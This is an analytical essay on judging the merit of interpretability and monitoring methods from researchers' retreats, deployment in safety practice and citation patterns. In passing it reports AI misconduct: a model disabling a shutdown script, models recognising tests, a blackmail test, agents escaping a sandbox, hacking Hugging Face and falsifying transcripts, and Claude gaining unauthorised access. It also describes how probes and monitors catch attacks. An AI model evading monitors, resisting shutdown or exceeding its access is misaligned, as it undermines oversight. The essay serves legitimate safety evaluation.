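Tan's decision to leave against the trend suggests that he was acting on his own evidence, which someone in an information cascade would ignore. But he also gives reasons to discount his testimony. He thought his technical findings weren't very good, and he blamed his limited progress partly on a lack of mentorship, poor self-management and, above all, low motivation. He was also about to start work with Owain Evans, whose research he admired, which gave him another reason to leave. His essay is better evidence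 of how people joined than of whether SAEs work. One exciting result persuaded him to commit, and his doubts came from working with the method afterwards.

### Were the two retreats independent?

DeepMind's retreat from SAEs in March 2025 was an example of enthusiasts changing their minds. Less than a year after releasing Gemma Scope, the team told the people who used it that the field had probably put too much into SAEs. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs for investigating mysterious failures and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. Meanwhile, they planned to study models trained to be deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between models.

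They justified the decision partly by citing negative results from three other projects, on probing, unlearning and steering. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind also co-wrote the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and their colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study. Only the steering study, by Wu and colleagues, had no authors from the team. Fewer independent groups had therefore reached the same conclusion than the citations suggest. The overlap doesn't make the results less credible, since these researchers had good reason to hope SAEs would do well.

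Anthropic didn't follow at first. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability. He thought recent advances had made it possible to understand the inner workings of AI before models became overwhelmingly powerful. He risked little by endorsing this research, because Anthropic was already closely associated with it. But the endorsement does show that the two companies hadn't simply changed direction together.

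DeepMind's team set out its new programme that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team dropped the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of models. Researchers would instead start with a safety problem, choose a measurable task on current models that reflects progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first. They could still explore out of curiosity, but would normally check after about two weeks whether they had found anything testable.

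In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had started with simple methods because tools that look inside the model took a lot of resources to use on one so advanced, and they didn't go further because the simple methods had answered their question.

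Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising them. Nanda describes how Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference as the model ran. With this simple steering vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better, according to DeepMind.

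Anthropic had probably done more than any other company to promote SAEs, so its researchers had good reason to favour them. Their use of steering vectors, the simpler method, in a real safety audit is therefore good evidence for that method. Nanda's praise for a competitor's work is also more convincing than praise for his own team's would have been.

Anthropic's later shift is harder to interpret. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included new SAE research and called SAEs a valuable tool. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and was giving more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

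He gave different reasons from DeepMind's in 2025. Models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude models had also been involved in incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems, and someone had to find out why. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if SAEs worked well but slowly, so the announcement adds little to the evidence against SAEs, though it suggests that a full understanding of models won't come soon enough for present needs.

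The two teams had also been discussing these questions with each other. Lindsey commented on DeepMind's December 2025 post before it came out, and the post includes a comparison of the two teams' methods. He preferred to explore freely and use objective tasks as a final check, while DeepMind wanted tasks to guide the research from an earlier stage. The influence may have gone both ways, since DeepMind's team had learned a lot from Anthropic's work on Sonnet. An evaluator shouldn't treat the two retreats as fully independent evidence.

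### A critic with a rival method

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been criticising mechanistic interpretability for years when DeepMind cut back. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A modern model takes up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly all of it, including the unusual cases in which dangerous failures often occur.

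Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointments going back to 2015. One is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image supposedly responsible for a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model, so the maps couldn't have been showing much of what it had learned. In 2023 DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of its Chinchilla model involved in one task, then found that they explained less when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should scale back.

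Hendrycks has an interest in that conclusion. He helped develop representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and the essay recommends it as the better approach. He would probably have criticised SAEs whether or not they worked, so his opposition is weak evidence that they don't. The experiments he cites are stronger evidence, because anyone can check them and their results don't depend on who cites them.

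The critic's stake in a rival method doesn't make him wrong. Difference in means, which beat SAEs at both tasks in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, is closely related to the techniques he favours. But in the essay he judges SAEs more strictly than his own approach. He criticises SAEs for losing to a simple baseline, then lists things that representation engineering has done but doesn't compare them to any baseline.

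The essay also shows why a critic's account of another group's retreat from a method is worth checking. The newsletter version says that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, which would be a judgement on the whole field. The version on the AI Frontiers website says only that DeepMind was deprioritising SAEs, which is what DeepMind had announced.

### The case for ambitious work

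Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the field is giving up too soon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares present methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. Full understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a well-behaved model may be either aligned or scheming. It should also stay useful for longer, because developers who know why a safety technique works are more likely to know when a new kind of model will break it.

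Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing its real activity with the activity the explanation predicts, then measuring how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. Gao admits this creates an incentive problem, because a more rigorous result can look no more impressive than an earlier, looser one. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

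As evidence of progress, Gao cites a well-known 2022 study that explained how a small model works out which name should come next in a sentence. The circuit described in the study contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

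One critic argued that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the aim is only to give fairly reliable answers, the critic saw little difference between that and pragmatic work. A supporter said that simple detectors are limited because developers who train a model against a detector may teach it to hide what the detector looks for, and that deeper understanding might let them correct the cause.

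The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team mainly argues that undirected research attracts more people than it needs because researchers enjoy it. The critic of Gao's post also wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue.

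Gao defends the goal without defending SAEs in particular. He led OpenAI's work on SAEs in 2024, but his main example of progress now comes from models trained with very few connections, although he still lists an SAE variant among the promising directions. He gives up little by supporting ambitious research, since it is what he does. An evaluator can therefore learn more from his change of methods than from his continued belief in the aim.

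### Converts who gain from converting

Nick Cammarata changed his mind in the opposite direction, as his 2026 essay on readable neurons shows. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he had left his earlier interpretability research feeling pessimistic about the field. Cammarata says the classic evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts had convinced him too, and that he and much of the field misread it. Admitting this is awkward for someone who helped produce the early research on neurons. But he now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if people believe models are easy to understand.

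Suppose a researcher with nothing to gain would announce such a conversion 20% of the time if the new view were right and 2% of the time if it were wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If an employer's interests raised those figures to 50% and 25%, the ratio would fall to 2. The conversion would still be evidence for the new view, but an evaluator should rely mainly on the neuron audits.

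Reactions to the essay also varied with expertise. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI employees outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought the work was merely fine. The employees' enthusiasm may not count as approval from a rival, because The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. There is no sign that this influenced the employees who praised the essay. Even a completed deal would be weak evidence that the theory is right, because a company may want to buy another for its staff or to keep them from a competitor.

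Adoption by Gao's team would be more persuasive evidence of merit. The team trains special models partly because ordinary ones are hard to untangle, and if Cammarata is right, much of that effort may be unnecessary. If the team tested the claim and then went back to studying ordinary neurons, it would be giving up some of the value of its own research.

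## Adoption in deployed safety practice

A company that builds a method into a product has more at stake than researchers who cite or extend it. The method uses computing power on every request, it can delay a release, and customers notice when it blocks something harmless. A company that keeps using the method despite these drawbacks probably believes it works, and has had a better chance than most outsiders to find out.

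Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described some drawbacks of the company's safeguards in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's filters are meant to let through almost no requests for help with biological weapons, so they also block a good deal of legitimate work. Biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made none generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei was defending his company's record, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several of the cases Amodei listed. Accepting these drawbacks is fairly good evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers seriously, but weaker evidence that the filters work, because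 a company can give up a lot for a poor safeguard.

### Four levels of deployment

"We use this method for safety" can mean several things, with very different costs.

| Level | What the company does | What it stands to lose | What an evaluator can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in a safety report | Describes the method or a result | Almost nothing | Somebody at the company knows the method |
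| Run in testing before release | Applies it to a new model | Staff time and computing | Specialists thought it might find something |
| Able to change a release decision | Delays or alters a model because of a result | Sales, and its lead over competitors | Managers trust it, as well as researchers |
| Running on live traffic | Checks real requests or answers | Computing on every request, and customers annoyed by false alarms | It is cheap enough to run and makes few enough false alarms to tolerate |

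The last two levels don't form a strict order. A monitor can check all of a company's traffic without anyone acting on its alarms, while a test that researchers run once can stop a release.

When a developer delays a model to work on safety, it is often hard to tell which method deserves the credit. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so this was a real sacrifice. But Anthropic wanted the time for work on security, monitoring and alignment together, so the delay is weak evidence for any single method.

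### Probes that check requests to Gemini

Probes have the strongest record on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes for recognising requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to pick out because they look much like requests from people defending their own systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions. A second language model could check every request, but if it were as capable as the first, it might double the cost of the service. A probe avoids most of that added cost.

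Google's engineers needed a probe that also worked on very long prompts, such as a request with several code repositories attached. A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. It missed 14% of the short attacks in the team's tests and 99% of the long ones, because the harmful part of a long prompt barely changes the average. If, to use invented scores, each of 50 harmful tokens scored +10 and every other token scored −1, a 100-token prompt would average +4.5, which is clearly suspicious, but a 900,000-token prompt would average −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

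An earlier design from Anthropic takes a running average of the score along the prompt and reports the highest value. This catches a short harmful passage wherever it occurs, but a long harmless prompt has many more places where the score might rise by accident. In the Gemini team's tests, the design missed only 2% of long attacks but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

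Training a probe on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team designed a probe that needs only short training examples. A small neural network first transforms the activations at each token. The probe then computes an average over every stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned are important, and outputs the highest average. The team also used a program to try about 2,500 designs automatically. Both designs they selected from that search also relied on the highest scores in the prompt instead of an average, but the search started from one of the team's existing probes, so it wasn't fully independent.

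| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| New probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
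| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The overall figure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then out of a million requests the new probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only about one alarm in 80 would be real, so a company that blocked every flagged request would soon get complaints from customers.

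The team therefore paired the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with very high scores and passes the rest to Flash. When Flash received about 8% of requests, the pair made fewer errors than either alone. One pairing outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

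More than a dozen colleagues who didn't write the paper helped to put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. This is a sign of merit, since they had less to gain from the method's reputation. But the published error rates come from test sets, and the team says only that its findings "informed" the deployment, so the live probes may differ from the ones tested. The team also warns that its techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

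Smith and colleagues' linear probe had detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but a similar design missed nearly every long attack here. Google's adoption is therefore evidence for the general approach of reading a model's activations with a small classifier, but not for the plain linear probe that most research papers use.

### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic's researchers had already worked on probes for the same purpose. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block jailbreaks, and in 2025 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues looked for a way to run them with less compute. The Gemini team reports that a probe that passed difficult cases to a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone. A follow-up paper in January 2026, with "production-grade" defences in its title, used activations from every layer of the model,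 whereas the Gemini probes use a single layer near the middle.

Two competitors, Anthropic and Google, developed probes for the same expensive problem, which is strong evidence that probes are useful for it. The two efforts weren't independent, since Google's team knew Anthropic's design and built on the same pairing of probe and language model. However, the team tested that design on its own data and replaced it after finding a serious fault, so the team was hardly following fashion. Cunningham's involvement is also informative, because he worked on probes when the task was to protect a product, despite having good reason to prefer sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the lead author of one of the first two papers that applied them to language models.

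Outsiders also have a reason to look for faults in Anthropic's filters, because the company pays them for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that hundreds of people have taken part in this bounty programme so far. Few research methods are tested by so many outsiders who are paid to break them. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system that could find as many weaknesses in its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants combined. It declared the goal met in October, based on its own comparison of the system with bounties it had run from April to September.

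### Interpretability tools in release testing

Anthropic has used SAEs before releasing models, though in a more limited role. When its researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for SAE features that had become more active during training. Some of these responded to fake or suspicious-looking content, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests. The SAEs helped the researchers decide what to investigate, but a simple steering vector worked as well as SAE features for suppressing this recognition.

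A newer tool turns activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. This process doesn't require the description to be true, and in principle the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. In practice the descriptions were readable, and on the team's tests they became more informative as training went on.

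Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. It refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about being tested, but the tool's description of its activations included the thought that the scenario seemed "constructed" to manipulate it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool found such suspicion more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model hardly ever mentioned it in most of them.

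That is better evidence of merit than a mention in a safety report, because auditors who read only the model's words would have missed most of these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. The tool, the audited model and the audit all came from Anthropic, but the team has released its code and trained versions for open models, so outsiders can look for cases where the descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni had led the comparison of SAEs with simple probes on 113 tasks, so he was presumably alert to the danger of a weak baseline.

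Lindsey wrote that by December 2026 tools of this kind were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. These monitors are now at the same level as the Gemini probes in the table of levels. But a company can run an extra monitor to test it without depending on it, and Lindsey's caution suggests that the text tools are still at that stage. His statement is credible because his team develops them.

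### Failures that nobody notices

Live use exposes a method's false alarms quickly because people complain when their work is blocked, but attacks that get through can go unnoticed because nobody complains about them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The company had to revise its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

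A working monitor may also be switched off where it is needed. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitor wasn't running on the test. Outside investigators had to rely largely on about 1,300 transcripts, and some of the agents had tried to falsify theirs. Henry searched the investigators' 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. There is no sign that anyone used a tool for reading a model's internal activity, though one might have been especially useful in this case.

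Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, which is standard in tests of hacking ability.

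Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic found while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These incidents are not evidence either way about how good the safeguards on released models are.

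### Stopping misuse and detecting misalignment

Probes that catch malicious users may not catch a malicious model. The Gemini probes read only the user's prompt, so they would miss harm that the model initiated after an ordinary request. Researchers also have few genuine examples of a capable model secretly working against its users, far fewer than the realistic attack requests that security experts could write to train the Gemini probes. A probe trained on artificial examples might learn features found only in those examples.

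Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows a similar difference in confidence. The company considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has unknown misalignment that affects its behaviour generally.

Even universal adoption can leave open whether a method spread because it improves alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and every major developer has used it or something closely related. Yet models still learn to get high scores without doing what people wanted. RLHF spread largely because it turns a raw language model into an assistant that people will pay for. Its popularity is strong evidence that it does this, but little evidence about whether a model will behave well when nobody can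 check its work.

### What companies gain from adopting a method

A safety method can also help a company sell its products. Some of Anthropic's business customers don't allow it to keep their conversations, and its older safeguards for them examined requests one at a time, which made it hard to recognise an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. In November 2026, the company launched a service that looks for patterns across conversations stored in the customer's own cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It can also flag agents that go beyond what their users intended. A Cisco engineer said this balance of privacy and safety was critical to wider adoption by security-sensitive organisations.

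The monitoring service addresses a real danger, since Anthropic had recently documented an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave tasks to others. But it also removes a reason for large customers to stay away, so Anthropic could have wanted to launch it even if its detection rate were mediocre. The launch alone is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring works.

A safety practice can also spread because it improves a company's reputation with recruits. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few have done so, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, generally likes this but sees a risk that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a practice because they think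 they should. A competitor may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. A practice could spread to every large developer this way without anyone checking that it works.

Cost can also keep a good method from being deployed. Running a small probe on every request costs almost nothing, but a more accurate monitor that doubled the cost of every answer might never get beyond a pilot. If a company doesn't deploy an expensive method, that is weak evidence against the method's merit, especially when the method is intended for rare but catastrophic failures that customers never see.

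### What outside reviewers can add

Secrecy about monitors may keep useful information from attackers, but it hides failures as well as successes. A method with no public record might be protecting millions of users, or a company might have abandoned it after a month.

Reviewers with access to unpublished material can reduce this problem. In October 2026, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident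 that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A safety record can be good for reasons unrelated to the safety methods. If current models couldn't cause a catastrophe even with every monitor switched off, the absence of one is almost no evidence that the monitors work. METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outsider who relied on the published report would have been too optimistic.

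The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. The company redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. This time METR also had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

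### Questions to ask a company

A funder or research lead often can't get this kind of access, but can still ask the company some specific questions.

- What did you do differently because of this method? A delayed release, a retrained model or a blocked group of attackers is a much better answer than a chart in a safety report.
- How many attacks does it miss, how many harmless requests does it flag, and what data did you use to measure this? The answer should cover long prompts and attackers who know about the defence. If the company has figures only from its own test set, it should say how closely that set resembles real traffic.
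- What would get worse if you switched it off tomorrow? A company that has compared its full system with and without the method can answer with a number. If a cheaper monitor would catch the same cases, the method adds little.
- Where isn't it running? Internal tests, unreleased models and customers with special privacy terms are all worth asking about separately.
- How would you find out that it had stopped working? One good practice is to send known attacks through the live system regularly, which should reveal a broken classifier in days instead of eleven months.
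- Who outside the company has seen the evidence, and could you have prevented them from publishing a bad result?

A company may refuse to give a monitor's error rates for security reasons. An evaluator should count this only slightly against the method, because companies tend to withhold these figures whether the monitor is good or bad. It is more worrying if the company can't name anything it changed because of the method, since it could usually describe one such decision without helping an attacker.

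## What citing papers do with the method

A company can refuse to explain how it uses a method, but most of the papers that cite the method are public, so an evaluator can read them. Many evaluators only count them. A citation count, like Bentley's keyword shares, shows how often a name came up but not why.

### Citation counts and reliability

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers that failed to replicate gained about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, which suggests that researchers don't mostly cite work that holds up. The gap is large, since papers in Nature and Science averaged around 40 citations a year and those in the economics and psychology journals between 3 and 10. The 80 papers came from three projects that had repeated experiments from leading psychology journals, leading economics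 journals, and Nature and Science. The projects chose papers by fixed rules, not for having suspicious results, and half of the 80 failed to replicate.

Before the replications, experts bet on which results would hold up. Their predictions were fairly accurate, and the results they doubted tended to have more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, though they can't test this with their data. An alignment paper with a startling demonstration could also be accepted on weaker evidence.

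They also went through about 2,000 papers that had cited the failed studies after the replications came out. Only 12% acknowledged the failure.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated how many citations each would have received without the failure, based on how citations usually rise and fall as papers age. After a failed replication, the average fell from about 24 citations a year to 21, a decline of 14%, and the effect grew over time.

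Both results can be true because the comparisons differ. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared papers that failed to replicate with papers that replicated, while Clark and colleagues compared the failed papers' citations with the number expected for those same papers. A failed paper that drops from 40 citations a year to 34 has lost 15% but is still cited far more than a replicated paper with 20.

The data differ too. The citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated was largest in Nature and Science, and in the psychology project alone it was small enough to be chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also stopped counting at the end of 2019, only a year after the Nature and Science replications appeared, so they could hardly have seen a slow decline. They estimate that the gap narrowed by about 1.2 citations a year after the replications, but the estimate is too imprecise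 to distinguish from no change. Clark and colleagues can't be sure that the replications caused the decline they found, because other criticism of the same papers was appearing in those years.

People keep citing papers even after journals retract them. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Citations of the retracted papers fell from 4.9 a year to 1.9, while citations of the others rose from 3.9 to 4.7. One paper, retracted in 2007, had 232 citations before its retraction and 1,192 afterwards. An automated service classified 28 of its citations as supporting it, 8 as disagreeing with it and about a thousand as only mentioning it.

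A high citation count is almost no evidence that a result is reliable. Alignment methods seldom fail as publicly as a retracted paper does, so the citation counts of the early sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers are a poor guide to how well SAEs later did against simpler methods.

### What a citation can mean

Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) separated references that a reader needs to follow a paper from perfunctory ones, which mainly acknowledge that other people have worked in the area. Only a paper's author really knows which is which. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 references. It mainly asked how much each reference had influenced the research choices in the author's paper.

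Respondents rated 54% of references as having at most a minor influence, such as adding a sentence to the discussion. They rated about 18% as having a major influence, meaning the reference shaped a core part of the paper, such as its theory or method, or motivated the whole project.

The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6% at one citation to 16% at 1,000 and 21% at 10,000. So people don't cite famous papers just to look well read. But some of this influence may come from fame itself. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents how many citations each paper had. For papers in the less cited half of their field, seeing the number lowered respondents' ratings of quality, novelty and significance, even though they had already cited the papers. Respondents also knew less about the content of the less cited papers they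 referred to. People may read about an obscure method only superficially because it is obscure. An evaluator should therefore compare a popular method with others about as well known.

A citation may also fail to support the sentence it is attached to. Corneille, Havemann and colleagues (2023), in *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles*, cite an estimate that about a quarter of the articles cited in leading general science journals don't fully support the claims they are cited for. They list 22 ways in which scientific writing can mislead, intentionally or not, and two of them are close to following fashion. One is defending a procedure with known flaws because many earlier studies used it. The other is treating the number of papers on a subject as a sign that the subject matters.

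### Sorting citations by machine

Reading hundreds of papers takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open language models on two standard collections of citing sentences that people had labelled. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

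| Purposes to choose from | Best model, given instructions and examples | Same model after extra training | Best earlier classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three: background, method, comparison of results | 80.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| Six: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison, future work | 61.7 | 68.5 | 76.5 |

The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. But people don't fully agree on the right answers either. In *MUSES* (2026), a project on finding the literature that shapes a researcher's next paper, two people sorted 300 citations into six roles. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

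The same project trained a classifier to identify citations that shaped the citing paper's ideas. It found 93% of them, but only 63% of the citations it picked were correct. If it picked 100 citations, about 63 would be correct and it would have missed about 5 others, so the true total would be about 68. An evaluator who reported 100 would overstate the number of influential citations by almost half. The error would probably be larger on an ordinary set of citations, because the test set contained an unusually large share of influential ones.

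A classifier can also give the same answer every time and still misread a citation. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave GPT-5 a 1975 footnote stating that one paper introduced a distinction and a second "reiterated" it. GPT-5 classed the citation as supplementary in all 30 runs. Yet in 1977 Nigel Gilbert, who co-wrote the second paper, had pointed out that the footnote could be a veiled criticism, because his paper had drawn the distinction without crediting the first. When Simons gave the model the full papers and asked for other readings, its answers included the same clues but usually treated them as a comment on the history of the idea. Small changes to the prompt altered which readings it favoured. Scientists often criticise each other this politely, so an automated count of critical citations is likely to be too low.

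AI may also be changing how papers cite each other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citing sentences from 1,746 papers presented at language technology conferences in 2025 and had six language models write replacements. In the human versions, 60% of citations only mentioned the other work, 21% supported it and 19% contrasted with it. In the replacements, 11% to 17% contrasted with it, depending on the model. Where a human had drawn a contrast, the model wrote a supporting sentence 12% to 31% of the time. The models also showed a bias toward papers that were already popular. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026, and authors may edit what a model drafts, but a well-known alignment method could now be receiving favorable citations that nobody thought about.

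### The missing study of alignment methods

No published study appears to sort citations of alignment methods by what the citing papers do with the methods. Navaie drew up a plan for coding at least 30 alignment papers, including some on interpretability, but it concerns how well the papers report their own evidence.

The closest evidence comes from *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024). It measured how much research on understanding language models had influenced the wider study of language technology, using a map of about 185,000 papers and a survey of 138 researchers. Most citations to this research came from outside the subfield. But other papers cited the subfield's most influential work mainly as background, less often for its methods and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other subjects, which often introduced a popular model or dataset,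 were cited most often for their methods.

Mosbach and colleagues then looked at 456 papers from outside the subfield that, according to the search engine Semantic Scholar, were strongly influenced by one of the subfield's ten most cited papers. Over a third of them proposed a new method. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects were not strongly influenced by any interpretability or analysis paper. In the survey, people who worked on interpretability and analysis rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may have read only its best papers.

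These results can't show how people use SAEs or inoculation prompting. The conference papers at the centre of the map date from 2018 to 2023, before most of the work on either, and the subfield included much that has nothing to do with safety. The map also left out research that appeared only on company blogs or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers often publish. Studying a particular alignment method requires a separate sample.

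### A sample that takes an afternoon

1. Get a list of citing papers from Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar. Delete duplicates and papers by the method's own authors.
2. Number the rest and let a random number generator choose 40. The first 40 search results won't do, because search engines tend to put well-known papers near the top.
3. In each paper, find every place that cites the method and read the paragraph around it. Then check the methods section, since a paper may praise a method in its introduction and never run it. At four minutes each, 40 papers take less than three hours.
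4. Give each paper one of the six codes in the table below. If several fit, choose the one that matters most to the citing paper's results. Note separately whether its authors ran the method, and whether they tested it on a downstream task.
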